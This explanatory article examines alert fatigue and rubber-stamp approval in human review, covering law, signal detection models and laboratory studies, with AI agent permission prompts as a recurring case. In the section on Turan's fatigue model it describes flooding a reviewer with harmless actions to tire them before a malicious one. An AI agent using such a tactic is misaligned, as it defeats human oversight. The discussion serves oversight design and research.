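# Alert fatigue and rubber-stamp approval at high review volumes

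## What counts as reviewing a decision

Many institutions require a person to look at a decision before it takes effect. For example, a doctor confirms a prescription after a drug warning, a bank analyst closes an alert about a suspicious payment, a judge signs a warrant, or a programmer lets an AI agent run a command. The *reviewer* is the person whose approval, rejection or override the procedure requires. *Alert fatigue* is a fall in reviewers' responsiveness to warnings, which observers attribute to the number of warnings the reviewers receive. *Rubber-stamp approval* is approval without an examination that could have led to a different answer. People who use either term about a busy office usually mean that volume is the cause, so that someone who would catch an error among ten items will miss it among a thousand. Testing that claim takes care because "volume" has several meanings and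 the usual records of review do not show whether anyone examined the item.

### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which it asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure is equally consistent with careful users whose agent rarely does anything wrong and with users who have stopped reading the requests.

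Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 requests, of which 30 are dangerous. One reviewer reads every request. The other refuses 30 requests for reasons unrelated to their content, such as being busy.

| | Dangerous requests (30) | Acceptable requests (970) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer refuses | 27 | 3 |
| Careful reviewer approves | 3 | 967 |
| Inattentive reviewer refuses | 1 | 29 |
| Inattentive reviewer approves | 29 | 941 |

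Both reviewers approve 970 requests, or 97%. The *base rate*, the share of all requests that are truly bad, is 3% for both. They differ in *catch rate*, the share of bad requests that the reviewer stopped. The careful reviewer stopped 27 of 30 (90%), and the other stopped 1 of 30 (about 3%).

An *alert* is a system's warning that a person should look at one item. If each permission request counts as an alert, 970 of the 1,000 are *false alarms*, because those items were acceptable. To *override* an alert is to dismiss it and go ahead with the original action. An override can be correct, as 967 of the careful reviewer's 970 overrides were.

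An approval rate is informative when the base rate, the share of requests that are bad, is known. A reviewer cannot catch more bad requests than they refuse, so the catch rate is at most the refusal rate divided by the base rate. If 10% of requests were dangerous, a reviewer who refused 3% of all requests could have caught no more than 30% of the dangerous ones, however closely they read. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, the same refusal rate would mean at least 29 wrong refusals for every 1,000 requests. But hardly anyone outside an experiment knows the base rate.

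Medicine has the same ambiguity. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on a US government patient-safety site, attributes alert fatigue to the number of alerts, made worse because the vast majority are clinically inconsequential. According to the primer, clinicians should ignore most alerts, but the danger is that they then ignore the critical ones too. A well-run ward with a badly tuned alert system would therefore have a high override rate. The primer also includes a cause in its definition of alert fatigue, saying that busy workers become "desensitized". *Desensitisation* means responding less to a warning because one has seen it many times. *Overload* means having more to examine than time and attention allow. Hospital researchers have tested the two as rival explanations, so it is better to leave both out of the definition and judge them on the evidence.

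### What "volume" can mean

The plainest meaning of review volume is the number of items per day. Clinicians in one study of primary care in the US Veterans Affairs system received more than 100 alerts a day, according to PSNet. It is hard to judge the burden from that count without knowing how much work each item requires. A hundred pop-ups at five seconds each take about eight minutes, while a hundred contested benefit claims could take months.

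Time per item is the length of the working day divided by the number of items. A reviewer with 240 items and eight hours has two minutes for each. Too little time harms a review by cutting it short, so that the reviewer knows where the error would be but stops before getting there. More staff or a longer day would increase the time per item, but a longer day also increases the number of items the reviewer has already seen in the session, which has separate effects. Late in a session, a reviewer may be tired or clicking out of habit, but may also have become better at the job after learning from forty similar files what a bad one looks like.

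The share of false alarms affects what reviewers expect. Someone who has seen 97 of the last 100 warnings come to nothing has good reason to think the next one will too, even when rested and in no hurry. Extra time would make little difference to that reviewer, so a better filter might be much more useful.

A backlog shortens the time available for each file only if somebody reacts to it, by hurrying or by setting a target. The pressure then favours whichever outcome is quickest to write up, which need not be approval. In an office where a refusal requires a single form and a grant requires a reasoned opinion, a drive to clear the backlog could just as well lead to more refusals.

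These quantities tend to change together, which makes field evidence hard to interpret. When a hospital switches off its least useful alerts, the number per day falls, the time available for each rises and the share of false alarms drops, all at the same time. If doctors respond better afterwards, the hospital cannot tell from a before-and-after comparison which change caused the improvement. Nor could a bank or a court use that comparison to predict the effect of hiring more reviewers alone.

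### Four ways to measure the quality of review

**Approval or override rates** are the most common measure because every logging system already records them. Besides the base-rate problem, they mislead over time as the tool changes. If the tool improves, reviewers should approve more of its output, but the rising approval rate will look like growing inattention. If the tool gets worse and the approval rate stays the same, the chart will look reassuring even though reviewers may be catching a much smaller share of errors.

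**Time spent** is most useful for identifying reviews that were too short to be real. Nobody can read a forty-page file in six seconds, so a log full of six-second approvals is strong evidence that no one examined the files. Above that minimum, the measure quickly becomes less reliable. An expert may need ten seconds for an item that takes a novice five minutes, and a window open for twenty minutes may have been left open during lunch. Average times can also hide rushed decisions on the few hard items, because a reviewer can reasonably approve the easy ones quickly.

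**The catch rate on probes** comes closest to measuring review itself. A *probe* is a known bad item that someone places in the stream on purpose. In a test reported in Anthropic's announcement, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automated classifier caught 89%. An approval rate could not have shown this, but a catch rate holds only for the kind of error in the probes. It overstates reviewers' accuracy if the probes are easier to spot than real errors, and understates it if they are harder. Reviewers who know about the probes may look more carefully than usual, and paid testers have less to lose from a ruined computer than its owner does. Small samples also make the rate imprecise. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 probes has a measured rate of 90%, but a standard 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97%. A reviewer who refuses everything catches every probe, so the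 catch rate has to be read alongside the rate of wrong refusals.

**Later reversal or harm** is what institutions ultimately care about, but it is recorded late and selectively. Courts reverse only the decisions that someone appeals. A lender learns which approved borrowers default but not which rejected ones would have repaid. A second reviewer who works from the same thin file may repeat the first one's mistake, and the record will then show that the decision survived review. Harm counts also tend to lack a denominator. PSNet cites a 2011 *Boston Globe* investigation that linked more than 200 deaths over five years to patient-monitor alarms that staff did not properly heed. That is good evidence that missed alarms kill people, but without the number of dangerous alarms that staff did answer, we can't calculate a catch rate or tell whether it was worse on busier wards.

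A study that measures both time per item and catch rate is much more useful than one that measures only one of them. When reviewers spend less time per item, a falling catch rate suggests that they are skimping, while a steady one suggests that they have learned the work.

### What the law requires of a human reviewer

Legislators have faced the same problem, because several laws treat a decision differently when a human took part in it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company could try to escape the article by having an employee click "confirm". The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered such an argument in April 2023, in a case that drivers brought after Uber deactivated their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber pointed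 to the employees who took part in the decisions, but the court found their part little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act describes effective oversight in terms of the reviewer's abilities. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarizes these as including the ability to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, intervene, and disregard or reverse those outputs. Overseers must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. None of these requirements concerns workload. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks contain little about whether overseers can realistically meet such requirements at each decision point. The objection seems right, since a reviewer with all of these abilities may have only four seconds per item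 to use them.

California's new rules on automated decisions, which take effect on January 1, 2027, exempt a system if a human is truly involved. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the three-part test for this, which again has no time requirement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

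Colorado has gone further in two places, the first of which is a right of appeal. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on the same day, lets people ask for "meaningful human review" if they lose a job, loan, lease or similar opportunity through a decision that an automated system materially influenced. The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or overturn the decision, must be trained, must consider the available primary evidence and must have enough information to understand the output and its limits. The statute also requires that the reviewer "does not default to the system output", a condition on behaviour that is much harder to document than training.

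This right extends only as far as is "commercially reasonable". The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) lists factors for judging that, including the organisation's size and capacity and the availability of qualified reviewers. A shortage of reviewers could therefore reduce the review an organisation owes people, although the organisation would have to prove its case, and the draft presumes review to be reasonable where the harm is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need. The draft defines a meaningful review as one that could change the outcome, which is nearly the opposite of a rubber stamp. It would also require a record of each review, with timestamps, the evidence available to the reviewer and a written justification.

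Colorado's other test applies to the original decision and determines whether the law covers the tool. The state's attorney general adopted rules on this in November 2026, and Staney (2026) quotes the adopted wording in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. If an employer sees an AI score or ranking of a candidate before or while deciding, the state presumes that the output materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person deciding analysed substantial information other than the output, "had the time reasonably necessary" to do so, and had the expertise and authority for an independent review. In the rules' example, a manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees the scores can probably rebut it, given evidence of that review, but a manager who hires the top name on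 a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot.

The mention of time was added later. In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) sought comment on two possible standards, neither of which listed time as a factor. One focused on independence, and an employer could satisfy it by showing that the manager recorded a judgment before seeing the output. The other focused on how much other information the manager had analysed, and with what expertise and authority.

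The adopted rules also count a decision that went against the AI output as evidence against the presumption. This is sensible for a single hire, since a tool that ranked the chosen candidate last plainly did not determine the outcome. But the rate of such decisions over many cases would have the same flaw as any approval rate, because the inattentive reviewer in the table also said no 30 times.

It is too early to know how any of this will work. Staney reported in early December that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final, and that a court order had suspended enforcement until two weeks after a ruling in a challenge by the AI company xAI.

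### A working test

Four conditions come up often enough in these laws to serve as a test of whether a person was in a position to review a decision:

- **Information.** The reviewer can see evidence about the item beyond the machine's verdict on it.
- **Time.** The reviewer has enough minutes for that evidence, given everything else in the queue.
- **Competence.** The reviewer knows the subject well enough to recognise a bad item, and knows where the system tends to fail.
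- **Authority to refuse.** The reviewer can say no without needing permission and without being punished for it. The Colorado draft would bar management from steering the reviewer and would require protection from retaliation.

Approval becomes a formality if a review fails any one of these conditions, as when a clerk has a week per file but no power to reject it, or a senior judge has full powers but only ninety seconds. Only time depends directly on volume, but a heavy load can also weaken the other conditions, for instance when an office under pressure starts sending reviewers a summary instead of the file.

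Passing all four shows that a person could have reviewed the item, but not that they did. The testers in Anthropic's experiment were free to refuse any command, yet they approved most of the dangerous ones. Colorado's requirement that a reviewer not default to the system's output is meant to ensure actual review, but timestamps and written justifications are only weak evidence of whether a reviewer met it. Testing this requires giving reviewers items whose correct answer is already known.

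## Models of why scrutiny falls as volume rises

A reviewer might catch a smaller share of bad items in a larger stream for at least three reasons. Bad items may have become rarer, so the reviewer wants stronger evidence before rejecting anything. A longer queue may leave less time for each item. Each review may also tire the reviewer slightly and make the next one worse. Each explanation has a mathematical model with simple assumptions, some of which are hard to believe.

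### Rare errors and low stakes

Signal detection theory describes how people decide, on uncertain evidence, whether a signal is present. In a review, each item looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Bad items look more suspicious than good ones on average, but the two groups overlap. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures how well the reviewer can tell the groups apart. The reviewer also needs a criterion, the level of suspicion at which they start refusing items.

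The best criterion depends on how common bad items are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Call the base rate p. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this impression from a bad item divided by the probability of getting it from an acceptable one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the item is bad are p/(1 − p) times that ratio. Refusing is cheaper on average once those odds exceed the cost of a wrong refusal divided by the cost of a miss, so the reviewer should refuse when

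likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a wrong refusal / cost of a miss)

Textbooks call a wrong refusal a false alarm. If half the items are bad and both mistakes are equally serious, the right-hand side is 1. If only 1% are bad, it is 99, and an impression that easily justified a refusal when half were bad is now far too weak. The table shows the results for a reviewer with a d′ of 2, assuming that impressions of good and bad items follow bell curves of equal width.

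| Base rate | Cost of a miss, in wrong refusals | Catch rate | Acceptable items wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 46% | 2% |
| 1% | 1 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 50 | 74% | 9% |

The reviewer is equally skilled and rested in every row. Volume affects the catch rate only if it changes the proportion of bad items. Suppose a system sends a reviewer 100 items, of which 50 are bad, and the reviewer catches 42. The operator then expands the review to 5,000 items, which include the same 50 bad ones. If missing a bad item and flagging a good one are still equally serious mistakes, the reviewer now catches about five. If the added items had contained the same proportion of bad ones as the original 100, the catch rate would have stayed at 84%.

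A stricter criterion for refusing items can reduce a reviewer's total mistakes, so it would be unfair to call the shift laziness. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are bad. A reviewer who kept the old criterion would miss 16 of them and wrongly refuse about 1,570 good items, making nearly 1,600 mistakes. A reviewer who adopted the stricter criterion would miss 90 but wrongly refuse only five, making 95 mistakes.

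However, approving all 10,000 items unread results in only 100 mistakes. If each mistake causes an hour of work, reading them all saves about five hours, which is less than two seconds per item and far less than the reading would take. If a miss causes 50 hours of work instead, reading saves about 2,800 hours, or 17 minutes per item. Some habitual approval is therefore a rational response to rare errors and badly set stakes.

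Reviewers weigh mistakes by the consequences they themselves face. A programmer who refuses a harmless command loses a few minutes immediately, while the damage from approving a harmful one may fall on a customer a month later. The institution may consider a miss fifty times worse than a wrong refusal, but if only wrong refusals bring complaints, the reviewer will treat the two as equally bad. Penalties for misses can also be too heavy, which in theory leads banks to report too many suspicious payments. In experiments, people miss more targets when targets are rare, but it remains an open question whether the model correctly explains why.

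### Queues and the time per item

The calculation so far held the reviewer's evidence fixed, but reviewers gather more evidence by spending more time. Suppose each minute with a file gives the reviewer an independent clue with a d′ of 1. The combined d′ then grows with the square root of the time, reaching 2 after four minutes and 3 after nine. If half the items should be approved and both kinds of error are equally bad, the reviewer decides 69% of items correctly after one minute, 84% after four and 93% after nine. This is the speed-accuracy trade-off, and the early minutes improve accuracy the most. In four hours, the reviewer can decide 60 items at 84% accuracy or 240 items at 69%.

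Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, worked out how long an examiner should spend on one case while others wait. The examiner runs imperfect tests one at a time and updates an estimate of the case's type after each. The best policy is to keep testing while the estimate lies inside an interval and give a verdict once it leaves. Under some further conditions, the interval narrows as the queue grows. With invented numbers, for example, an examiner with a short queue might keep testing while the chance that a case is bad lies between 2% and 40%, but with a long queue only while it lies between 5% and 20%.

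Alizamir and colleagues also show that congestion can make it best to give a verdict that goes against the test results. This could happen when a single suspicious result isn't enough to outweigh a low base rate. The examiner would run another test if nobody were waiting, but approves when the waiting room is full.

A lower catch rate when volume is high may be the right choice for the whole system if waiting does harm. An hour's delay matters a great deal for a patient in pain, but very little for a fraud file that has been open for a month. Hurrying the fraud file therefore reduces accuracy for little benefit.

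People do not follow the optimal rule closely. Kremer and de Véricourt (2023), in *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, tested a model of this kind in the laboratory and found that participants reacted too weakly to the queue, stopping too early when it was short and too late when it was long. If reviewers behave the same way, some will scrutinize cases in a long queue more than is optimal, and the backlog will grow.

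Good evidence from working hospitals shows that staff speed up under load. *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety* (Kc and Terwiesch, 2009) examined about 17,000 trips by patient transporters and 2,740 heart and chest surgery admissions at one US hospital. Transporters moved patients about 3% faster when load rose by 20%. In the surgical unit, a 10% rise in load was associated with stays about 20% shorter, after adjustment for the patients' condition and for how overworked the unit had recently been.

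Current load had no statistically significant effect on deaths in hospital, but deaths rose with overwork, measured as load above its usual level over the preceding week. A rise of 0.1 in overwork, on a scale where 1 is a full unit, went with a rise of about 2.2 percentage points in the death rate, from an average of 6.8%. Staff also slowed down after a sustained rush. Higher load led to earlier discharge, which went with slightly more deaths in the following month, but this affected an estimated fewer than one patient in 1,000.

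This suggests that short and long periods of heavy work should not be averaged together. *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, a study of hospital occupancy, finds that as occupancy rises, length of stay first increases, then falls as staff speed up, and then increases again once they can no longer compensate by working harder.

Surgical care is very different from approving alerts, and Kc and Terwiesch list baggage screening, port security and loan underwriting as settings where the effect of load on quality still had to be tested. When errors are rare, spending less time per item could sharply reduce the share of them that reviewers catch. In the last row of the table above, 1% of items are bad and a miss is weighted 50 times as heavily as a wrong refusal. If the reviewer's d′ of 2 came from spending four minutes per item, cutting that to one minute would lower the catch rate from 74% to 43%,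 even if the reviewer chose the best criterion for the weaker evidence.

### A reviewer worn down by earlier reviews

In both models so far, the thousandth item gets the same reviewer as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption. The setting is a guard, a piece of software that scores each action of an AI programming agent for risk and either lets it run or escalates it to a person. Every escalation uses up some of the person's attention, so the guard's own policy makes the reviewer better or worse. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

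r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

where l is the number of reviews so far, C is the reviewer's capacity and r_min, the floor, is 0.2. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything for 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further review, and reaches the floor of 20% at the 65th.

If ten bad items are placed at random in a queue of 25, the reviewer catches all ten. In a queue of 65, the reviewer catches about 7.5 on average, and in a queue of 200, about 3.8. Adding 135 harmless items to the queue of 65 therefore means nearly four fewer catches, because many of the bad items now come up when the reviewer is already worn out.

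A guard that escalates too little lets danger through by itself, and one that escalates too much wears out the reviewer. Safety plotted against the escalation rate therefore has the shape of an inverted U. Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions, many of them chosen to be hard to judge:

| Capacity C | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through if the guard escalates everything |
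|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, as the paper states. The inverted U follows from that assumption, so it is not evidence that real reviewers behave this way. The specific percentages are even less informative. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, and a perfect guard would have escalated only those 83, or 66% of the total. The safest escalation rates, 64% to 72%, probably reflect this mix more than reviewer fatigue. For an agent whose actions are nearly all harmless, the safest rate could be far lower.

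The formula also ignores time. Scrutiny falls as much after 65 reviews in an hour as after 65 spread over a week, and breaks have no effect. The formula also assumes that reviewers start out perfect, which is optimistic. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment performed worse than even Turan's minimum for an exhausted reviewer.

Turan also reports that three AI personas, set up to be cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance, often disagreed about which actions were risky. Their kappa was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, so the language model's labels depended heavily on its instructions. Human reviewers could disagree more or less than the personas did.

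The model is more useful for thinking about an attacker, who could submit many harmless actions to tire the reviewer before a malicious one. In Turan's simulation with C = 25, a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions gives this attack a 40% chance of success after 50 filler actions. With a guard that escalates 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 fillers, but by 250 it reaches its maximum success rate of about 80%. The exact thresholds depend on the assumed curve, but an attacker would have some reason to try this against any reviewer who tires.

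Other researchers build fatigue or capacity into "learning to defer", methods in which software decides which cases to handle and which to pass to a person. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models expert performance as a curve that rises during a short warm-up and then declines. Its system, FALCON, counts the cases already sent to the expert and sends fewer as the expert tires. FALCON beat older methods on four image datasets, but the experts were simulated. When the simulated expert stayed accurate throughout, dividing the cases no longer did better than giving them all to either the software or the expert, whichever was more accurate.

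*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) treats capacity as a fixed cap on each person's cases and does not model fatigue. Its system, DeCCaF, divides fraud alerts among a classifier and nine analysts, who were also synthetic in this study. It cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with simpler methods. How well such a cap works depends on how accurately the manager estimates what an analyst can handle.

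Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, provide a rare check against real people. They examined the records of 2,571 crowd workers who had each labelled 200 small pictures of subjects such as cats and trucks. Only 18 workers, fewer than 1%, lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first hundred pictures and the second. Turan's formula with C = 25 predicts that the average worker's accuracy would fall from 56% to 20%. Labelling a cat is easier than judging a shell command, and a larger C would fit the data better, but people's accuracy clearly does not always collapse after a few dozen items.

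Mou and colleagues had the same problem when modelling radiologists. They took the rise and fall in performance over a working week from a study of trainees' reports and scaled it to a realistic range of accuracy. The resulting changes were too small to affect which cases the software should pass to the radiologist, so the team had to amplify the changes to give their method something to adapt to.

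### Telling the models apart

All three models are consistent with a falling catch rate, but they predict different changes in the reviewer's wrong refusals. The table starts from the earlier example of a reviewer who has four minutes per item, in a stream where 1% of items are bad and a miss is weighted 50 times as heavily as a wrong refusal. Each change in the table lowers the catch rate to about 44%. The last row follows Turan in representing wear as a tired reviewer approving some items without looking.

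| | Catch rate | Acceptable items wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 74% | 9% |
| Harmless items added until only 0.2% are bad | 44% | 2% |
| One minute per item instead of four | 43% | 12% |
| Tired reviewer approves 40% of items unread | 45% | 5% |

A reviewer who has only become harder to convince that an item should be refused makes far fewer wrong refusals. A rushed reviewer makes slightly more, because the evidence is worse. If a reviewer skips items, wrong refusals and catches fall in the same proportion. An office could measure the catch rate with probes, and the wrong refusals by having a second person recheck everything the first refused. Real reviewers may well do all three at once, so the pattern would seldom be this clear.

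The timing of misses also helps distinguish the causes. If reviewers miss errors because they tire, they should miss more of the probes that come late in a session, even when the mix of items and the time per item stay constant, and should recover after a rest. If the queue is the cause, misses should rise and fall with the backlog at any hour of the day. Doubling the staff would help in both cases, but not if reviewers miss errors because errors are rare, since one in every hundred items each reviewer sees would still be bad.

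Without known correct answers, review data are rarely enough to determine why scrutiny fell. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approvals hold steady, or that fail to rise as an agent's work becomes more complex. Either pattern would be a reason to look closer, but shorter reviews could mean that the reviewer is hurrying, is tired, or has sensibly concluded that nearly everything is fine.

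*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard the inference is even with a lot of data. The study followed 400 people on the code-sharing site GitHub who repeatedly reviewed code changes from AI agents over seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments on the code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

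Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: justified trust, a growing backlog, and habituation (reviewers inspect less after a run of good experiences). They favour habituation because they would expect reviewers with justified trust to keep inspecting as closely. This argument is weak, since reviewers mostly comment on problems and would have less to comment on if the code were better. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a backlog, but this includes time when nobody was looking at the submission. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved, an improvement that would also have raised approvals.

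## Laboratory experiments on rare errors and repeated warnings

In an experiment, unlike in GitHub's records, the researcher knows which items are bad and decides how often they appear. The researcher can also change one condition, such as the share of false alarms, while keeping the others fixed. Psychologists have studied lapses of attention this way since the 1940s, mostly with students, simple displays and small rewards.

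### Long watches

The Royal Air Force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem in 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his 1948 clock test, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in short, equal steps for two hours and had to respond whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly.

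Psychologists call this fall in detection the *vigilance decrement*. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on it. Mackworth reduced or removed the decrement with a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the vigilance decrement one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but researchers still disagree about its cause. Observers might become worse at telling targets from non-targets (a lower d′), or they might want more evidence before reporting a target (a stricter criterion). In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of the ability to tell targets from non-targets in most of them, with an average standardised effect of 0.71.

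However, people in these tests rarely report a target that isn't there. Someone who has merely become more reluctant to respond should make fewer correct reports and fewer wrong ones, but wrong reports that are already near zero have little room to fall, so the change shows up as a loss of ability in the usual calculation. Thomson and colleagues showed this by asking people to spot the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. For some participants, they added the names of other creatures as decoys. Judged on targets and decoys alone, these participants had become more reluctant to respond over time but no worse at telling the two apart. Klein and Feltmate accept that some apparent losses of ability are artefacts, but think it would be wrong to dismiss all of them.

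The reluctance may be learned. According to a reanalysis of 30 studies that Klein and Feltmate describe, participants start out expecting too many targets and then respond less as they discover how few there are. If so, part of the decrement is an adjustment to a low base rate and would occur even in someone who never tired.

The clock test also differs from most review work because the pointer's jump is over in an instant, whereas a file stays open until the reviewer decides. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal remains in view. The decrement is therefore more relevant to a guard watching live cameras than to a clerk working through a queue. Broadbent's conclusion also makes it less surprising that so few of the picture labellers in Mou and colleagues' data got worse.

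### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, participants searched displays somewhat like X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), suspected that many of these misses were hasty key presses. Someone who has answered "no" hundreds of times may do so again just before noticing the target. They asked 20 people to look for a tool in displays of up to 18 objects, such as toys and birds. Ten could press an extra key to reverse their previous answer.

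| Displays with a tool | No extra key: tools missed | No extra key: tools wrongly reported | Extra key: missed before corrections | Extra key: missed after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 27% | 10% |

After corrections, people did not miss more tools at 2% than at 10%. The remaining rise from 4% to 10% was not statistically significant, but ten people are too few to rule out a real rise.

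The results for the group without the extra key fit the signal detection model closely. The averages in the table give a d′ of about 3.7 in all three rows, so these participants could apparently recognise a tool equally well each time but were less willing to report one. The match is probably partly luck, since each rate of wrong reports comes from fewer than ten errors.

Later work limited Fleck and Mitroff's explanation to easy searches. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports that a chance to correct the answer made only a marginal difference when the search was hard. Eye tracking suggests this is because people look at fewer of the objects in each display as targets become rarer (*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*), and they can't correct a mistake about an object they never looked at.

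Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, with no consistent change in their ability to tell targets from other items. The signal detection model predicts this, but it doesn't account for people ending their search sooner when they expect to find nothing. A reviewer may therefore hurry even when there is no queue.

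The size of the shift is less certain. Smaller studies found larger shifts, perhaps because studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could also get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

The shift was also larger when the experimenter told people after every display whether they were right. Few offices give such feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate the problem in offices. In some related experiments without feedback, the effect reversed, and people began to count milder cases as part of a category as clear examples became rare. A reviewer who never learns the outcome of a decision might start refusing harmless items once the bad ones disappear.

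Professional training does not seem to keep people from missing rare targets. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which Wolfe's team had newly trained US airport screeners check five sets of bags. Weapons were rare in every set but the fourth. The screeners caught a larger share of them in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. One exception is *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, which reports no rise in misses for rare lesions even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

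Some kinds of bad item are also much rarer than others. Players of the game Airport Scanner look for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appear less than 0.15% of the time. Their catch rate was 27% for those 30 and 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, a good overall catch rate could hide a very low one for an unusual threat.

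### Planting targets in the stream

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tested seven changes meant to help people detect rare targets, including slowing them down and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the seven increased detection. That change inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly, but it also increased wrong reports.

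Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the planted targets through the session instead. Their 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Some students also received 50 probes, each with a T and followed by feedback. These students caught more of the real targets than they did without probes, and wrong reports stayed rare. Scattered probes worked about as well as a concentrated burst.

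The probes raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. In a further experiment, Becker and colleagues found that this apparent increase in targets mattered more than the feedback. When people searched for two different letters, the benefit depended on how often the probes contained the same letter as the real target. Planting obvious errors would therefore do little to help a reviewer find subtle ones.

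Many countries already require something similar at airports. *Threat image projection* adds stored X-ray images of weapons or bombs to the images of real bags and tells screeners at once when they have found a fictional threat. In the United States, a screener whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. The added images do not always look convincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners considered about two-thirds of a sample realistic.

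Probes thus change the performance they measure. If an office plants enough of them to make bad items seem common, it will probably record a higher catch rate than it would get without them. Probes are also not always the best use of effort. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that they did no better in a simulated breast-screening task than having two people read each image.

### Alarms that are often false

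In the studies described so far, people searched every item themselves, but in many jobs a machine searches first and the person responds to its alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The rest responded to all of the alarms or to none.

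Matching is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes the true alarms. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true. Someone who answers 25 at random will answer about six of the true ones and miss 19. Answering all 100 would be better if missing a true alarm is more than three times as bad as answering a false one, and answering none would be better if it is less than three times as bad. The students' choices may have been less random than this, because the alarms also differed in urgency.

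Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system. *Compliance* means acting when the system gives a warning, and *reliance* means taking no precautions when it is silent. A bank analyst complies by investigating a flagged payment and relies on the system by leaving unflagged payments alone. False alarms are a reason to comply less, while missed frauds are a reason to rely on the system less. A bank cannot measure reliance if it records only how analysts handle alerts.

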